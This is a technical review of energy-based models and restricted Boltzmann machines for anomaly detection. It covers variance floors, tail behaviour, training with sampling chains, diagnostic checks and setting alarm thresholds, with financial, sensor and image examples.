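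Suppose two thermometers in the same tank give standardised readings with a correlation of 0.95. The variance is 1.95 along the diagonal, where the readings agree, and 0.05 across it, where they disagree. A reading of (1, −1) is a clear sign of a fault. Under a Gaussian with the correct covariance, its cost relative to the centre is

(1² + 1²) / (2 × 0.05) = 20 nats

Now take an RBM with σ = 1, with all its mixture centres and its visible bias on the diagonal. The hidden units receive the same total input at (1, −1) as at (0, 0), so the structural term doesn't change. The cost is

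(1² + 1²) / (2 × 1) = 1 nat

A reading of (2, 2), where both thermometers are high, should score about 2 nats. If the centres reproduce the spread along the diagonal, the model gives (2, 2) roughly that score, and so ranks this ordinary reading as more unusual than the fault. The floor also gives low scores to inputs with unusually little variation.

The floor also limits the correlations the model can reproduce. If the centres contribute a variance of s to each of two features, the correlation between the features is at most s/(1 + s) when σ = 1. A correlation of 0.95 requires s to be at least 19, which would give each feature a variance of at least 20 instead of 1. The model must therefore weaken the correlation, inflate the variance or do some of both.

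### Rentala's study of market regimes

Rentala examined these problems on 19 daily financial series. They included the S&P 500 share index, Treasury yields, corporate bond spreads, oil, gold, the dollar, and several measures of expected volatility such as the VIX, which is derived from option prices. The training data covered 2013 to 2019, a fairly calm period. The test data covered 2020 to 2025, including the 2020 crash and the 2022 inflation shock.

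Rentala compared two conditional RBMs. One took standardised inputs and had Gaussian visible units with variance fixed at 1. The other had binary visible units and represented each value by 16 bits.

Rentala checked the tails with quantile plots, which compare values at the same rank in two distributions. The Gaussian model's synthetic data fitted the centre of the real distribution well but were close to normally distributed, with tails that were too thin. Rentala attributes this to the quadratic term in the assumed energy function, not to a training failure.

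The mixture result supports that explanation, but the plots alone don't establish it. In at least the binary model's comparison, the real data came from after 2020, but the model had learned from the calmer years before. Even a model with the right kind of tail could have produced too few extremes in that test.

The Gaussian model's correlation matrix looked much like that of the real data, while the binary model's correlations were far too weak. The Gaussian model's close match is surprising for strongly correlated series because of the variance floor. With exact sampling and a visible variance of 1, the synthetic data would need much more variance than the real data to match its correlations. Rentala doesn't report the variance of the synthetic data, so we can't tell from the plot how the model achieved this match.

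The Gaussian model's free energy rose sharply in the 2020 crash, and it also distinguished the more volatile periods of 2018 from calmer ones in the training data. After the crash, free energy fell back while the VIX stayed high. Rentala had expected free energy to settle at a higher level after 2020, but found too little evidence for a firm claim.

In the binary model, noise hid both the 2020 crash and the 2022 shock. Rentala attributes this to the encoding, in which a tiny change in a value can flip many bits. For instance, going from 32,767 to 32,768 flips all 16 bits.

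Rentala then plotted the two parts of the Gaussian model's free energy separately. During the crash, the quadratic term rose sharply and the structural term became sharply more negative. Rentala concludes that the model detected a distinct "crisis regime" rather than just large movements.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Large inputs tend to make the structural term more negative because they give some hidden units large positive total inputs. In the two-unit example, the input (4, −4) is far from every normal cluster and has a free energy of 8, yet its structural term still falls from about 0 to −8. A fall like this does not show that the model has learned the pattern, and the training period contained no crash on the scale of 2020.

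A fairer test would shuffle each crash day's standardised returns among the series, or flip some of their signs. If the visible biases are near zero, either change has almost no effect on the quadratic term. If the structural term were much more negative for the real crash days than for the altered ones, that would support Rentala's interpretation.

Rentala also suggests that if the VIX spikes while the structural term stays flat, the VIX may be overstating risk, because correlations have not shifted much. The thermometer example is a counterexample, since at (1, −1) the correlation has clearly broken but the structural term is the same as at the centre. The comparable market event would be a day when the VIX rose and its three-month counterpart fell. A model with σ = 1 could miss this even though both series are among its inputs.

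With 19 series of unit variance and fixed visible biases, the quadratic term must average at least 9.5 over the period used for standardising. Rentala describes it as very close to zero in normal markets, but it can look that small only next to the enormous spike of 2020.

The study has no labelled anomalies and reports no AUROC or false-alarm rate. It also sets no threshold, so there is no way to tell how many ordinary days would have raised an alarm before the crash did. The comparison with the VIX is weak evidence because the VIX is one of the 19 inputs, and a jump in it raises the quadratic term directly. The results show that a Gaussian RBM responds to a historic crash, but not that it detects crises better than a simple sum of squared returns would.

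### Earlier RBMs for market data

Most earlier work used RBMs to generate realistic market data, not to detect anomalies. In *The Market Generator*, Kondratyev (2019) proposed an RBM with binary units and a transformation that let it handle real values. In later slides, Kondratyev (2020) compared generated and real returns for the dollar–yen exchange rate from 1999 to 2019 and listed outlier detection as a further application.

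*Improving the Robustness of Trading Strategy Backtesting with Boltzmann Machines* (Lezmi, Roncalli and colleagues, 2020) tests the tails more clearly. The researchers simulated 10,000 observations of four correlated features with known distributions and trained both kinds of RBM on them. One feature had a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and another was a mixture of two Gaussians. They compared generated samples with the training data, so a change in market conditions could not affect the result. The table shows their figures for the Student-t feature, with averages over 50 runs for the generated samples.

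| Statistic | Training data | Gaussian RBM | Binary RBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.409 | 1.355 | 1.540 |
| 1st percentile | −3.590 | −3.054 | −5.008 |
| 99th percentile | 3.862 | 3.240 | 4.255 |
| Correlation with the mixture feature | −57% | −48% | −31% |

The Gaussian RBM had 128 hidden units and trained for 100,000 passes through the data, yet both tails were too short.

The paper describes scaling the data to unit variance so that σ can be ignored, which normally means setting σ to 1. But the generated standard deviations were 2% to 4% below those of the training data for all four features. The variance floor rules this out if σ is 1 and the sampling is exact, so some step must have differed from this description.

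Dividing each percentile's distance from the mean by that sample's standard deviation removes the effect of scale. The 1st percentile is then 2.54 standard deviations below the mean in the training data and 2.25 in the generated data, compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian, so a difference in scale does not fully explain the generated data's thin lower tail.

The binary RBMs of Lezmi and colleagues and of Rentala both used 16 bits per value, but the first had tails that were too heavy and the second had tails that were too thin. The different test periods may explain part of this. If the bins cover only the range of the training data, a binary model trained on 2013 to 2019 can't generate a larger movement than any in those years. Its quantile plot would then flatten at the ends, as Rentala's did. This suggests that thin tails can have more than one cause, and that the quadratic term explains them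 only in the Gaussian model.

### Learning σ

The most direct way to lower the variance floor is to let training choose σ. Cho, Ilin and Raiko (2011), in *Improved Learning of Gaussian-Bernoulli Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, did this by learning the logarithm of each visible unit's variance, which keeps the variance positive. An RBM they trained on face images with all variances fixed at 1 produced very noisy samples, and further training with learned variances removed much of the noise. On small patches of colour photographs, the learned variances were between 0.028 and 0.043, compared with 0.055 to 0.070 for the pixels.

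In the thermometer example, σ² = 0.05 would restore the full 20-nat penalty for (1, −1). But covering the long diagonal with such narrow Gaussians would take about 19 centres, spaced 2σ apart across three standard deviations on each side. A smaller σ also makes the tail problem worse. A valid reading one unit beyond the last centre gets a penalty of 10 nats when σ² = 0.05, but only 0.5 when σ = 1.

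Training also becomes less stable. Cho and colleagues' models diverged when trained with a fixed learning rate, and the divergence became pronounced as the variances shrank. An adaptive learning rate prevented this.

### Transforming the inputs

Lezmi and colleagues recommend replacing each value by its rank and mapping the ranks to a standard normal distribution. They tested this on 5,354 daily returns of the S&P 500 and the VIX, after smoothing the prices. After they reversed the transformation, the Gaussian RBM's 1st percentile for the S&P 500 was −1.88%, compared with −1.93% in the training data, and its 99th percentile was 1.49%, compared with 1.61%. The correlation between the two series was −76%, compared with −71% in the training data.

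*Quantum Boltzmann Machines* (2023) tested RBMs on currency returns and found a less clear benefit from transforming the data. With the transformation, the models reproduced the lower tails slightly better for most currency pairs but overestimated some of the upper tails.

Ranking removes information that may matter for detection. The largest of 5,354 training values maps to about 3.6 or 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the exact formula, and contributes at most about 7 nats to the score. If the program gives every larger value the top rank, a reading ten times the training maximum gets the same score as the maximum itself. This prevents false alarms on valid extremes but can hide a failed sensor. A separate check for values outside the training range would catch such readings.

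Ranking each feature separately also leaves the variance floor in place, because the transformed features still have unit variance and can still be tightly correlated. Whitening solves this by rescaling the data to have unit variance in every direction. The reading (1, −1) then lies 6.3 units from the centre, and its quadratic term is the correct 20 nats even with σ = 1. Wang and colleagues recommend whitening because the mixture components then don't have to represent covariance.

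Whitening greatly magnifies any combination of features that barely varied in training, so even a slight drift in calibration can raise an alarm.

Other models represent the covariance directly. In the mean-covariance RBM, described by Wang and colleagues, a second group of hidden units controls the covariance of the visible units, so the Gaussians in the mixture don't have to be spherical.

### Reporting the two terms separately

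Showing the quadratic and structural terms alongside the free energy can reveal when they cancel each other. In the machine example, a separate limit of 12 on the quadratic term would accept the centres of all three normal clusters and flag (4, 4). It wouldn't help detect the broken correlation, which raises the quadratic term by only 1 nat and leaves the structural term unchanged.

The split between the quadratic and structural parts is also not unique. Softplus(x) equals x + softplus(−x), so swapping a hidden unit's "on" and "off" states moves a linear term from the structural part to the quadratic part. In the machine example, changing a to (4, 4) and reversing the signs of all the weights and hidden biases leaves the free energy of every input unchanged. But the quadratic term is now 0 at (4, 4) and 16 at (0, 0), the reverse of its earlier values.

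Two training runs could therefore learn the same distribution, yet inputs that count as extreme under one could count as ordinary under the other. Measuring squared distance from the mean of the training data instead of from the visible bias avoids this ambiguity.

### Heavy-tailed energies

Rentala proposes replacing the Gaussian visible units with Student-t units or using a Huber energy, which is quadratic near the centre and linear beyond a chosen distance δ. In the table below, z is (v − a)/σ. The Student-t energy with 3 degrees of freedom is 2 log(1 + z²/3), and the Huber energy has δ = 2.

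| z | Gaussian, z²/2 | Huber | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 18 | 7.1 |

In the Student-t column, σ is a scale parameter, and the standard deviation is √3 times as large. The Student-t energy is 7.1 nats at z = 10 and 9.2 nats at exactly 10 standard deviations. Both are far below the Gaussian energy of 50, which greatly reduces false alarms on valid extremes. The lower energy weakens real alarms just as much, because a broken sensor that reports z = 10 also adds only 7.1 nats. Even z = 100 adds only 16.2.

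Substituting the new energy into an RBM can also break the model. The hidden units lower the free energy roughly in proportion to v, while the Student-t energy grows only logarithmically. With one hidden unit of weight 4 and bias −8, the free energy at z = 10 is 7.1 − 32, or about −25, compared with almost 0 at the centre. The partition function Z is then infinite, and the most extreme readings score as the most normal. A Huber energy avoids this only if the combined weight on each visible unit stays between −δ and δ for every hidden state.

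Centring a Student-t distribution on each m(h) would give a valid mixture, but the sum over hidden states would no longer factorise. Welling, Hinton and Osindero used a different design for natural images in *Learning Sparse Topographic Representations with Products of Student-t Distributions*. Their model applies several filters, each a weighted sum of the pixels, and makes the probability of an image proportional to the product of the Student-t probabilities of the filter outputs. The energy is then a sum of logarithms computed directly from the input.

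Such a filter can also detect broken correlations. If it measured the difference between the two thermometers' readings, its output would have a standard deviation of 0.32 in normal operation. At (1, −1) the difference is 2, or 6.3 standard deviations. With that standard deviation as the scale, the Student-t energy is 5.3 nats, which is well below the correct value of 20 but more than five times the penalty in the RBM with σ = 1.

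## Training a model whose energy can be trusted away from the data

Even a well-chosen energy function has to be fitted to data, and training data fill only a tiny part of the input space. A detector also needs sensible energies in the rest of the space, because most anomalies lie there.

### The likelihood gradient

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the average of log p(v) = −F(v) − log Z over the training data. The derivative of log Z is minus the model's own average of ∂F/∂θ, so the gradient has two parts:

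∂/∂θ (mean log p) = −⟨∂F/∂θ⟩_data + ⟨∂F/∂θ⟩_model

The brackets stand for averages. Each update lowers the free energy of training inputs and raises the free energy of inputs drawn from the model. In a binary RBM, the update to the weight w_ij is proportional to how often v_i and h_j are both on in the data minus how often they are both on in the model's samples.

Programs usually draw those samples with a Markov chain, a sequence of small random moves. If the chain runs long enough, it visits inputs in proportion to their probability under the model, but during training it rarely runs that long.

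Suppose the input space has three regions, A, B and C, each with an adjustable energy that starts at 0. The training data are 75% A and 25% B. Each update changes a region's energy in proportion to its share of the chain's samples minus its share of the data. If the chain moves freely between A and B but never reaches C, training ends as follows.

| Region | Share of data | Share of chain's samples | Final energy | Model's true probability |
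|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | −0.55 | 52% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 0.55 | 17% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0 | 30% |

C never occurred in training, but its energy is lower than B's, so a detector would rate it as more normal than a quarter of the training data. An exact sampler would draw 30% of its samples from C, and the next updates would raise C's energy.

In a neural network, the regions share parameters, so updates elsewhere would also shift C's energy. *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (Yoon, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the result then depends on the design of the energy function. One of its designs uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the energy, which tends to be high for inputs unlike the training data. The quadratic term of a Gaussian RBM has a similar effect, since it raises the free energy of remote inputs even if the chain never reaches them.

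### Contrastive divergence

Contrastive divergence starts each chain at a training input and runs it for only a few steps. If the energy is too low near the data, the chains drift into that region and the update raises the energy there. The method therefore constrains the energy only within a few steps of the training inputs.

In the three-region example, chains too short to leave their starting regions would produce samples in exactly the same proportions as the data. Every update would be zero, so even the energies of A and B would stay at their starting values.

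In *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) examined a part of the gradient that most programs leave out. Changing the energy also changes where the chains go, which adds this third term to the two above. They measured the term while training on CIFAR-10 and found that it was not negligible. They argue that without it, the network often learns an energy surface that makes sampling difficult.

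They estimated the missing term by differentiating through the last sampling step and rewarding samples for being far from their nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples. They also started most chains from stored samples instead of training images and applied random flips, blurs and colour changes to help the chains reach new regions.

Their CIFAR-10 model distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (SVHN) with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.63 for an earlier energy model. But Yoon and colleagues later re-evaluated the method and obtained lower scores. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) lists both sets of scores.

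| OOD images | AUROC, Du and colleagues | AUROC, Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Textures | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The CIFAR-100 result fell almost to chance. The cause of the gap is unclear, though different training runs or checkpoints could produce one. Du and colleagues suggest that their method detects OOD images better because it leaves fewer spurious low-energy regions. Their main ablation added the changes one by one and measured image quality and training stability, so it does not test this explanation.

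### Persistent chains

Persistent contrastive divergence continues its chains from one update to the next, so they can travel farther from the data. *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* (Zhang, Tan and Ou, 2023) uses a one-dimensional example to show why this may still not be enough. The training data were 750 values around −2 and 250 around 2, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1.

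The stored samples reproduced the 3:1 ratio, so the energy at x = −2 should have been lower than at x = 2 by log 3, or about 1.10. Instead it was substantially higher than at x = 2, and also higher than at x = 1, where there were no data. In other training runs, the order of the two clusters' energies could reverse.

Once the stored samples match the data, the gradient is zero and training stops. Each chain stays in its own cluster, and its moves depend only on energy differences within that cluster. Adding 5 to the energy of every point around −2 would therefore leave the chains' behaviour almost unchanged. If the chains can't cross the gap between clusters, persistent training constrains the shape of the energy within each cluster but not the offset between them.

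In a factory with two operating modes, for example, the detector might raise constant false alarms in one mode and miss faults in the other, even though the training samples looked right for both.

### Short Langevin chains

Deep energy networks usually rely on Langevin sampling, which moves an input a short way downhill in energy and adds noise:

x ← x − (α/2) ∇E(x) + √β · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise. If α and β are equal and small, the samples from a long chain closely follow the model's distribution. *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models* (Kim and Ye, 2022) studies three common shortcuts: taking 100 steps or fewer, making α much larger than β, and starting chains from a mixture of stored samples and random noise.

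They trained a network on two equally common clusters, at −0.5 and 0.5, using 40 steps and an α ten times as large as β. The chains started at random points between −1 and 1, and their final positions matched the data. But the trained model assigned one cluster a much lower density than the other, and it assigned a large part of the empty space a higher density than the lower-density cluster.

Kim and Ye trace this to two causes. The first is that a short chain usually ends in the valley where it started, so the number of samples in a valley depends on how many starting points lead into it and is a poor measure of its depth. The second is the ratio ρ = α/β. If a chain with this ratio converges, it samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−ρE), so training can settle on energy differences that are ρ times too small.

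Dividing every energy by ρ would not change how inputs rank, but it does harm when the offsets between clusters are also wrong. Suppose the model's energy is 2 nats too high throughout one of two otherwise identical Gaussian clusters. With ρ = 1, any input within 2 standard deviations of the other cluster's centre scores as more normal than the centre of the cluster whose energy is too high. With ρ = 10, that distance grows to 6.3 standard deviations.

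Starting chains from noise leaves a further gap in high dimensions. If each of 784 pixels is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the image almost always lies about 16.2 units from a uniform mid-grey image, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. An all-black image lies 28 units from the grey one. The chains therefore begin in a thin shell that doesn't include the all-black image. Training constrains the energy in that shell, around the data, and along the paths between them, but other regions can have almost any energy.

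Stored samples did not solve the problem in Kim and Ye's one-dimensional test. The store came to resemble the data, and chains restarted from it stayed in their clusters.

Their alternative replaces the chains with a large set of points. The program repeatedly moves these points towards higher density and pushes them apart if they get too close. It then weights each point by exp(−E) to approximate the model's average. They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, and averaged the results of three training runs.

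| OOD images | FPR95, short chains | FPR95, spread points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.7% | 2.2% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 50.6% | 1.8% |
| NotMNIST (letters) | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Images of a single shade | 20.0% | 1.0% |

The two largest improvements are on MNIST and KMNIST, but Kim and Ye selected their models by FPR95 on validation images from those two collections, so the other two rows are fairer evidence. Those rows still show an improvement, though a much smaller one for letters.

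### RBMs trained out of equilibrium

An RBM has the same problem if its chains stop before reaching equilibrium, where their samples follow the model's own distribution. A model with two visible bits and one hidden unit is small enough to calculate exactly. In this example, both weights are 10, both visible biases are −5 and the hidden bias is −8. Each chain starts from random bits and takes one step, which draws the hidden unit given the bits and then new bits given the hidden unit.

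The hidden unit is on for 69% of the samples. Almost all of these are (1, 1), and almost all the others are (0, 0). If the training data have exactly this distribution, the two parts of the gradient cancel and training stops.

But the free energies are wrong. F(1, 1) is 2.0 lower than F(0, 0), which makes (1, 1) 7.4 times as probable under the model, although it is only 2.2 times as common in the data. If the same chains run for another 100 steps, the share of samples with the hidden unit on rises to 83% and eventually approaches 88%.

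Such an RBM can still generate realistic data if the user starts the chains as in training and runs them for the same number of steps. This doesn't help an anomaly detector, because the formula for F doesn't depend on the number of steps. The score always refers to the equilibrium distribution, which training never compared with the data.

### Score matching and recovery likelihood

Score matching avoids sampling altogether. It fits the gradient of the log-density, known as the score, which does not depend on Z. With one variable, the program minimises the average over the training data of

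½ E′(x)² − E″(x)

where E′ and E″ are the first and second derivatives of the energy. The formula uses only derivatives at the training inputs, so it constrains the slope and curvature of the energy there. Adding a different constant to the energy of each separate cluster leaves the result unchanged. Score matching therefore has the same undetermined offsets as persistent training, and it leaves the energy of empty regions free.

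Denoising score matching adds noise to each training input and trains the model so that its energy falls in the direction of the original input. This constrains the slope of the energy as far from the data as the noise reaches. Diffusion models repeat the process at many noise levels, and the highest levels cover the space between clusters.

Diffusion recovery likelihood trains an energy model on noisy data in a related way. Given a noisy image x, the model has to recover a slightly less noisy version y, using the conditional energy

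E(y) + |y − x|² / (2σ²)

The added term keeps the chain close to x, which makes sampling much easier. Zhu and colleagues note that in theory the method still recovers the right parameters for the whole distribution. But if σ is small, each chain compares energies only over short distances. Small errors could add up over a long path between two clusters, and training would have no direct comparison of the two ends to correct them.

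### Connecting separate regions

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the offsets by training a single energy function U(x, t) on images x at many noise levels t, with one partition function shared across all levels. Their sampler alternates between changing the image at the current noise level and drawing a new noise level for that image with probability proportional to exp(−U(x, t)). A chain can therefore move to a high noise level, where the clusters merge, and come back down in a different cluster. If one cluster's energy is too low, too many chains end there and training raises that energy.

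They trained this model and several others on Fashion-MNIST and used the estimated log-density as the score.

| Training method | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, EMNIST letters | AUROC, KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent chains | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Hybrid (95% stored samples, 5% noise) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Diffusion recovery likelihood | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Score-based diffusion model | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
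| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.09 means that a model trained only on clothing scored a random digit as more normal than a random piece of clothing 91% of the time. The hybrid method differs from persistent training in only 5% of its starting points, yet it did far worse. Zhang and colleagues found that it behaves more like training from pure noise, with log-densities that ranged over about a million units.

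The results only partly support the idea that wrong offsets cause these failures. Wrong offsets should affect the persistent model, but on EMNIST it came within 0.01 of the new method. The diffusion model also did badly, although its training covers the space between clusters, so other causes must contribute, at least for that model.

### Training methods since 2023

Much of the later work adds a second network to give the sampling chains better starting points. Cui and Han (2023), in *Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching*, start the chains from the output of a generator, which they train on both real images and the energy model's samples. Training then raises the energy of the images the chains reach from those starting points. Their model, trained on CIFAR-10, detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.94 but CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of only 0.64. Zhu and colleagues use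 a similar network at each noise level of recovery likelihood, which cut the number of sampling steps from 30 to 15.

*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) puts its helper model, an autoencoder, in the middle of the sampling chain. Each cycle takes ten Langevin steps, passes the result through the autoencoder and takes ten more. The autoencoder moves samples towards realistic images and removes sampling artefacts. A penalty on squared energies stops the energies from growing without limit, a problem illustrated by the hybrid model's enormous energy range.

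Zemouri trained the model on MNIST thirteen times. In the nine runs with tabulated detection results, the highest AUROC reached at any point during training was between 96.5% and 98.4%. These figures can't be compared with the results above, because they are peaks and Zemouri does not name the OOD images. The design may also weaken detection. If the autoencoder pulls every sample back towards realistic images, the chains spend less time in strange regions, and training has fewer chances to raise the energy there.

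The same study gives some direct evidence about energies away from the data. Zemouri hid part of each digit and found that the average energy rose with the amount of damage, at least for this kind of damage. It was 3.12 when a central square covered 20% of the image, 6.85 at 30% and 11.00 at 50%. After the model filled in the missing parts, the averages were between 0.68 and 1.43.

These methods make sampling faster or bring the samples closer to real data. None of them guarantees that the chains will find every low-energy region.

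### Checks to run on a trained model

A practitioner can look for many of these faults without examples of anomalies. The easiest check extends Hinton's overfitting test to samples from the model, which should have about the same free energies as the training and held-out data. If the last layer of an energy network is a weighted sum, maximum likelihood training is complete only when the average energies of the data and the samples are equal. Du and colleagues monitored training with the difference between these averages and found that it stayed close to zero in stable runs and spiked in unstable ones.

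A large energy gap between data and samples is a warning sign, even though it may look like good separation. Zemouri compared four rules for choosing a checkpoint, and the one that picked the largest gap often chose models that generated poor images with little variety. A gap of zero doesn't prove success either. In the three-region example, the chain's samples have exactly the same average energy as the data, even though region C holds 30% of the probability.

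Running longer chains can expose problems that don't show up in the shorter training chains. A practitioner can start some from held-out data and some from noise, run them for perhaps 10 to 100 times as many steps as in training, and track both F and simple statistics such as the share of samples in each known cluster. A steady drift means that the training chains stopped too early. In Zhang and colleagues' test on digits, long chains from the hybrid model turned most starting images into the digit 1. If chains from data and chains from noise settle into different proportions, they are not crossing between clusters, and the offsets can't be trusted.

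Stable chains are not strong evidence that a model's energy can be trusted away from the data. Recovery likelihood produced fairly stable long chains on digits, but the version trained on clothing had an AUROC of 0.09.

A more aggressive search follows the energy downhill without adding noise. Du and colleagues ran this search for 1,000 steps. With an older model, it produced strange colours on CIFAR-10 and random textures on a collection of faces, while with their own model it produced natural-looking images. The detector would accept any meaningless input found this way as normal.

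A practitioner can test the model just outside the data by damaging held-out inputs by known amounts, as Zemouri did. For sensor readings, this could mean adding noise, freezing one channel or swapping values between records. F should usually rise as the damage increases. If one type of damage lowers it, the detector will probably miss similar faults.

Annealed importance sampling gives an estimate of log Z, which lets the practitioner compare the model's log-likelihood on held-out data with that of a simple baseline, such as a single Gaussian for real-valued data or independent units for binary data. An energy model with a lower log-likelihood than this baseline has not learned a useful density.

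The estimate can also make the model look better than it is. If the sampler misses a spurious region, it will underestimate Z and make every log-likelihood too high. In the three-region example, missing C would give a Z of 2.31 instead of 3.31, which adds 0.36 nats to every log-likelihood. Repeating the estimate with more intermediate models may reveal the error. For an RBM, testing the program on a version small enough to compute Z exactly also helps.

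Finally, the practitioner should train the model several times with different random seeds and score the same held-out inputs each time. The comparison should use ranks rather than raw free energies. It should also check the order of known subgroups, such as products or operating modes, because a reversal like the one between Zhang and colleagues' two clusters could leave the ranking within each subgroup intact. Detection can vary too, and in three of Zemouri's best results FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 15.8%, although AUROC ranged only from 96.8% to 98.4%. Agreement between seeds is only partly reassuring, because every run uses the same energy function and sampler and may miss the same regions.

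## Setting a threshold and measuring detection on tabular data

Because a free energy value means nothing on its own, the threshold has to come from the scores of normal inputs.

### Choosing a quantile of normal scores

Users usually set aside some normal records before training, compute their free energies afterwards and set the threshold at a high quantile. For about 1% false alarms, the threshold is the value that 99% of these free energies fall below. Training records are unsuitable for this because an overfitted model gives them unusually low free energies, which would make the threshold too low and cause too many false alarms on new records.

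Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a version of this method that comes with a guarantee. It compares a new input v with n held-out normal records and calculates

p = (number of held-out scores at or above F(v) + 1) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the user will tolerate. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α, provided that a new normal input is exchangeable with the held-out records, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The input's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The unknown log Z shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect p. The limit on false alarms holds even for a badly trained model, though such a model may catch few anomalies.

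With 999 held-out records and α = 1%, the detector raises an alarm if at most nine held-out scores are at least as high as the new one. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest held-out score. With only 50 held-out records, p cannot fall below 1/51, or about 2%, so a detector with α = 1% would never raise an alarm.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of held-out records the user might have drawn, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the fact that the actual rate follows a beta distribution. In the example with 999 records, the rate averages 1% but has a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.7%. A user can be 90% sure of staying below 1% by using the sixth-highest score instead of the tenth, which lowers the average rate to 0.6%.

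Exchangeability often fails for sensor data because neighbouring readings resemble each other and conditions change over time. For example, a threshold set on a heating system's winter readings may not work for its summer readings. Using the held-out records to decide when to stop training also weakens the guarantee, because the chosen model then fits those records unusually well.

Sometimes the only available training data include outliers. Do and colleagues trained their mixed-data RBM on unlabelled records of this kind and set the threshold at a percentile of the training scores. In their synthetic data, 5% of the records were outliers, and they flagged the top 5% of scores. This method works only if the user knows roughly how common outliers are. If the true share were 1%, flagging the top 5% would make at least four-fifths of the alarms on the training data false.

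### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 90% of anomalies, and one input in 1,000 is anomalous. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 90 of the 100 anomalies and 999 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

The table gives the share of real alarms for other cases, always with 90% of anomalies caught.

| False-alarm rate | 1 in 10 inputs anomalous | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
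|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 8% |

Many published tests use data in which about one record in ten is anomalous, so their precision (the share of alarms that are real anomalies) can look far better than it would in practice. A stricter threshold usually catches fewer anomalies, which the table does not account for.

Axelsson (1999) made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that security staff would soon ignore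 every alarm. Setting a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with the formula for p takes at least 99,999 held-out normal records.

Users can also directly limit the expected share of alarms that are false to a chosen level α. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from lowest to highest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on space shuttle data with 1,000 held-out records, using an isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random splits separate it from the rest. With α set to 20%, the procedure caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

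This procedure also needs many held-out records when anomalies are rare. If a batch of 100,000 inputs contains 100 anomalies, and all of them score higher than each of 999 held-out records, they all get the lowest possible p-value, 0.001. With α = 20%, the procedure flags inputs with this p-value only if there are at least 500 of them. About 100 normal inputs would probably get it too, making about 200 in total, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. With 99,999 held-out records, the lowest p-value would be 0.00001, and five inputs with that p-value would be enough.

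### The cumulative distribution of the score

Sekimoto and Yasuda set the threshold for Gaussian RBMs using the cumulative distribution of the free energy, which gives the probability that a sample from the trained model has a free energy at or below a given value. The user chooses a probability, such as 0.9, and the threshold is the free energy at which the distribution reaches it.

Calculating the distribution exactly would require an integral over all possible inputs. Sekimoto and Yasuda instead treat the training data as if the model had generated them, and fit a smooth curve to their free energies. The curve comes from a second Gaussian RBM with a single visible unit, which is small enough to integrate numerically.

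The curve starts at the lowest free energy any input can have. Simulated annealing searches for this minimum by drawing samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−βF(v)) while gradually raising β. At β = 1 this is the model's own distribution, and at high β the samples gather where F is lowest.

If β is a whole number, the annealed distribution is that of an RBM with β copies of its hidden layer. The visible units depend only on the average of the copies of each hidden unit. If unit j is on with probability μ_j, this average is approximately Gaussian for large β, with mean μ_j and variance μ_j(1 − μ_j)/β. The program can therefore draw one number per hidden unit instead of β numbers, so the computation per step does not grow with β. It then draws the visible values with their usual variance divided by β. As β rises, the noise disappears and the search settles at a low point.

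They tested the search on models trained on images of the digit 6 and of coats. For the digit model, the lowest free energy it found was about −81,500, compared with about −68,100 for their earlier method. For both models, the minimum it found was lower than the free energy of any training image. The densest point of a high-dimensional distribution can be quite unlike its samples, so this isn't necessarily a fault. Annealing is certain to find the true minimum only if β rises extremely slowly, so a practical search may stop at a local minimum.

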